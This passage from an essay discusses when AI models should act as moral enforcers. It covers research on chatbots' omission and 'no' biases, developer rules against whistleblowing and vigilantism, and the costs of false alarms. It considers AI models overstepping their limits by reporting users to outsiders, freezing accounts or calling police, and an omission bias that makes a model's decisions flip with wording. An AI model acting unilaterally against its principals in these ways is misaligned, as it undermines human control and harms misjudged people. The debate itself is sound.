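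In a second experiment, with 474 people, the researchers found the same omission bias, and most of the models also had a bias toward answering "no". Their advice could therefore reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should we stop this shipment?" and "Should we let this shipment through?" The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source.

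These experiments included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced, so newer models may behave differently. Preferring inaction is also not always a mistake. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may have a principle against killing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case against bombing civilians to reduce the total number of deaths relies on a similar principle. But no such principle can justify reversing a decision because the case is worded differently. An auditor can easily test for that by giving the AI enforcer every case in both forms and rejecting any decision that changes.

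### What developers tell their models to do

Two leading developers have published rules meant to keep their models from becoming enforcers. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, barred models from taking it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI wants people to control what its models pursue, so a model takes its goals from a published chain of command rather than from its own view of what is good for the world.

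The Model Spec includes a small positive duty. If a model sees evidence that someone's life is in immediate danger, it should take limited, reasonable steps, such as giving safety information or suggesting where to get help. It should stay within the conversation and not look for hypothetical harms. This duty is close to the easy-rescue laws of continental Europe, which also require little and apply only in emergencies.

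Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches a similar result in a different way. It asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and puts many limits on intervening against harms it hasn't been asked to address. A few absolute prohibitions cover conduct such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. These restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent such an attack by any means available. As the constitution points out, Claude can therefore always obey all of them at once by refusing. Refusing would not guarantee compliance with a rule that also counted omissions.

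Anthropic's reasons mostly concern what Claude can know. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or learn the wider context, and people may deceive it into intervening. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake, so an error can be repeated across a huge number of conversations. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. It accepts that such reporting could be right in principle, but doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. Claude may still raise concerns or decline to take part, and it should give people basic safety information when a life is at risk.

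D'Alessandro adds a more general reason to put safety first when it conflicts with an AI system's moral principles. People can usually undo a safety measure later, which isn't true of extinction or a permanent dictatorship. He limits this argument to extreme harms, so it supports keeping a guardian AI under human control much more strongly than it supports silence about a dangerous prescription.

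The obvious objection is that these limits let people die. Suppose a ministry uses a model to prepare its budget, and the model forecasts that a cut to the vaccine program will kill 300 children. The model can warn the minister and refuse to hide the forecast. If the minister goes ahead, the limits forbid the model to send the forecast to a newspaper, even though that might save all 300 children. Harris would say that whoever wrote those limits shares responsibility for the deaths.

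I think the objection is right that the limits have victims, but a model would intervene by mistake more often than the objection assumes. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day, and in 100 of them it could prevent a death by acting on its own. Suppose it recognizes 99 per cent of those cases and mistakes 1 per cent of the other conversations for deadly emergencies. It would then intervene correctly 99 times a day and wrongly about 100,000 times. If intervening means adding a sentence about where to get help, saving 99 lives justifies 100,000 mistakes. If it means freezing a bank account or sending the police to someone's home, the mistakes would ruin many people and probably kill some.

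The numbers are invented, and the balance would shift if models became much more accurate or if a person checked each alarm before anyone acted on it. The ministry case is also easier than most, because the model has the forecast and a single reader could confirm its contents. A developer could let a model report such a forecast to an independent health inspector who has the power to question the minister. People could then count how many reports this small exception produced, and how many were wrong, before allowing another.
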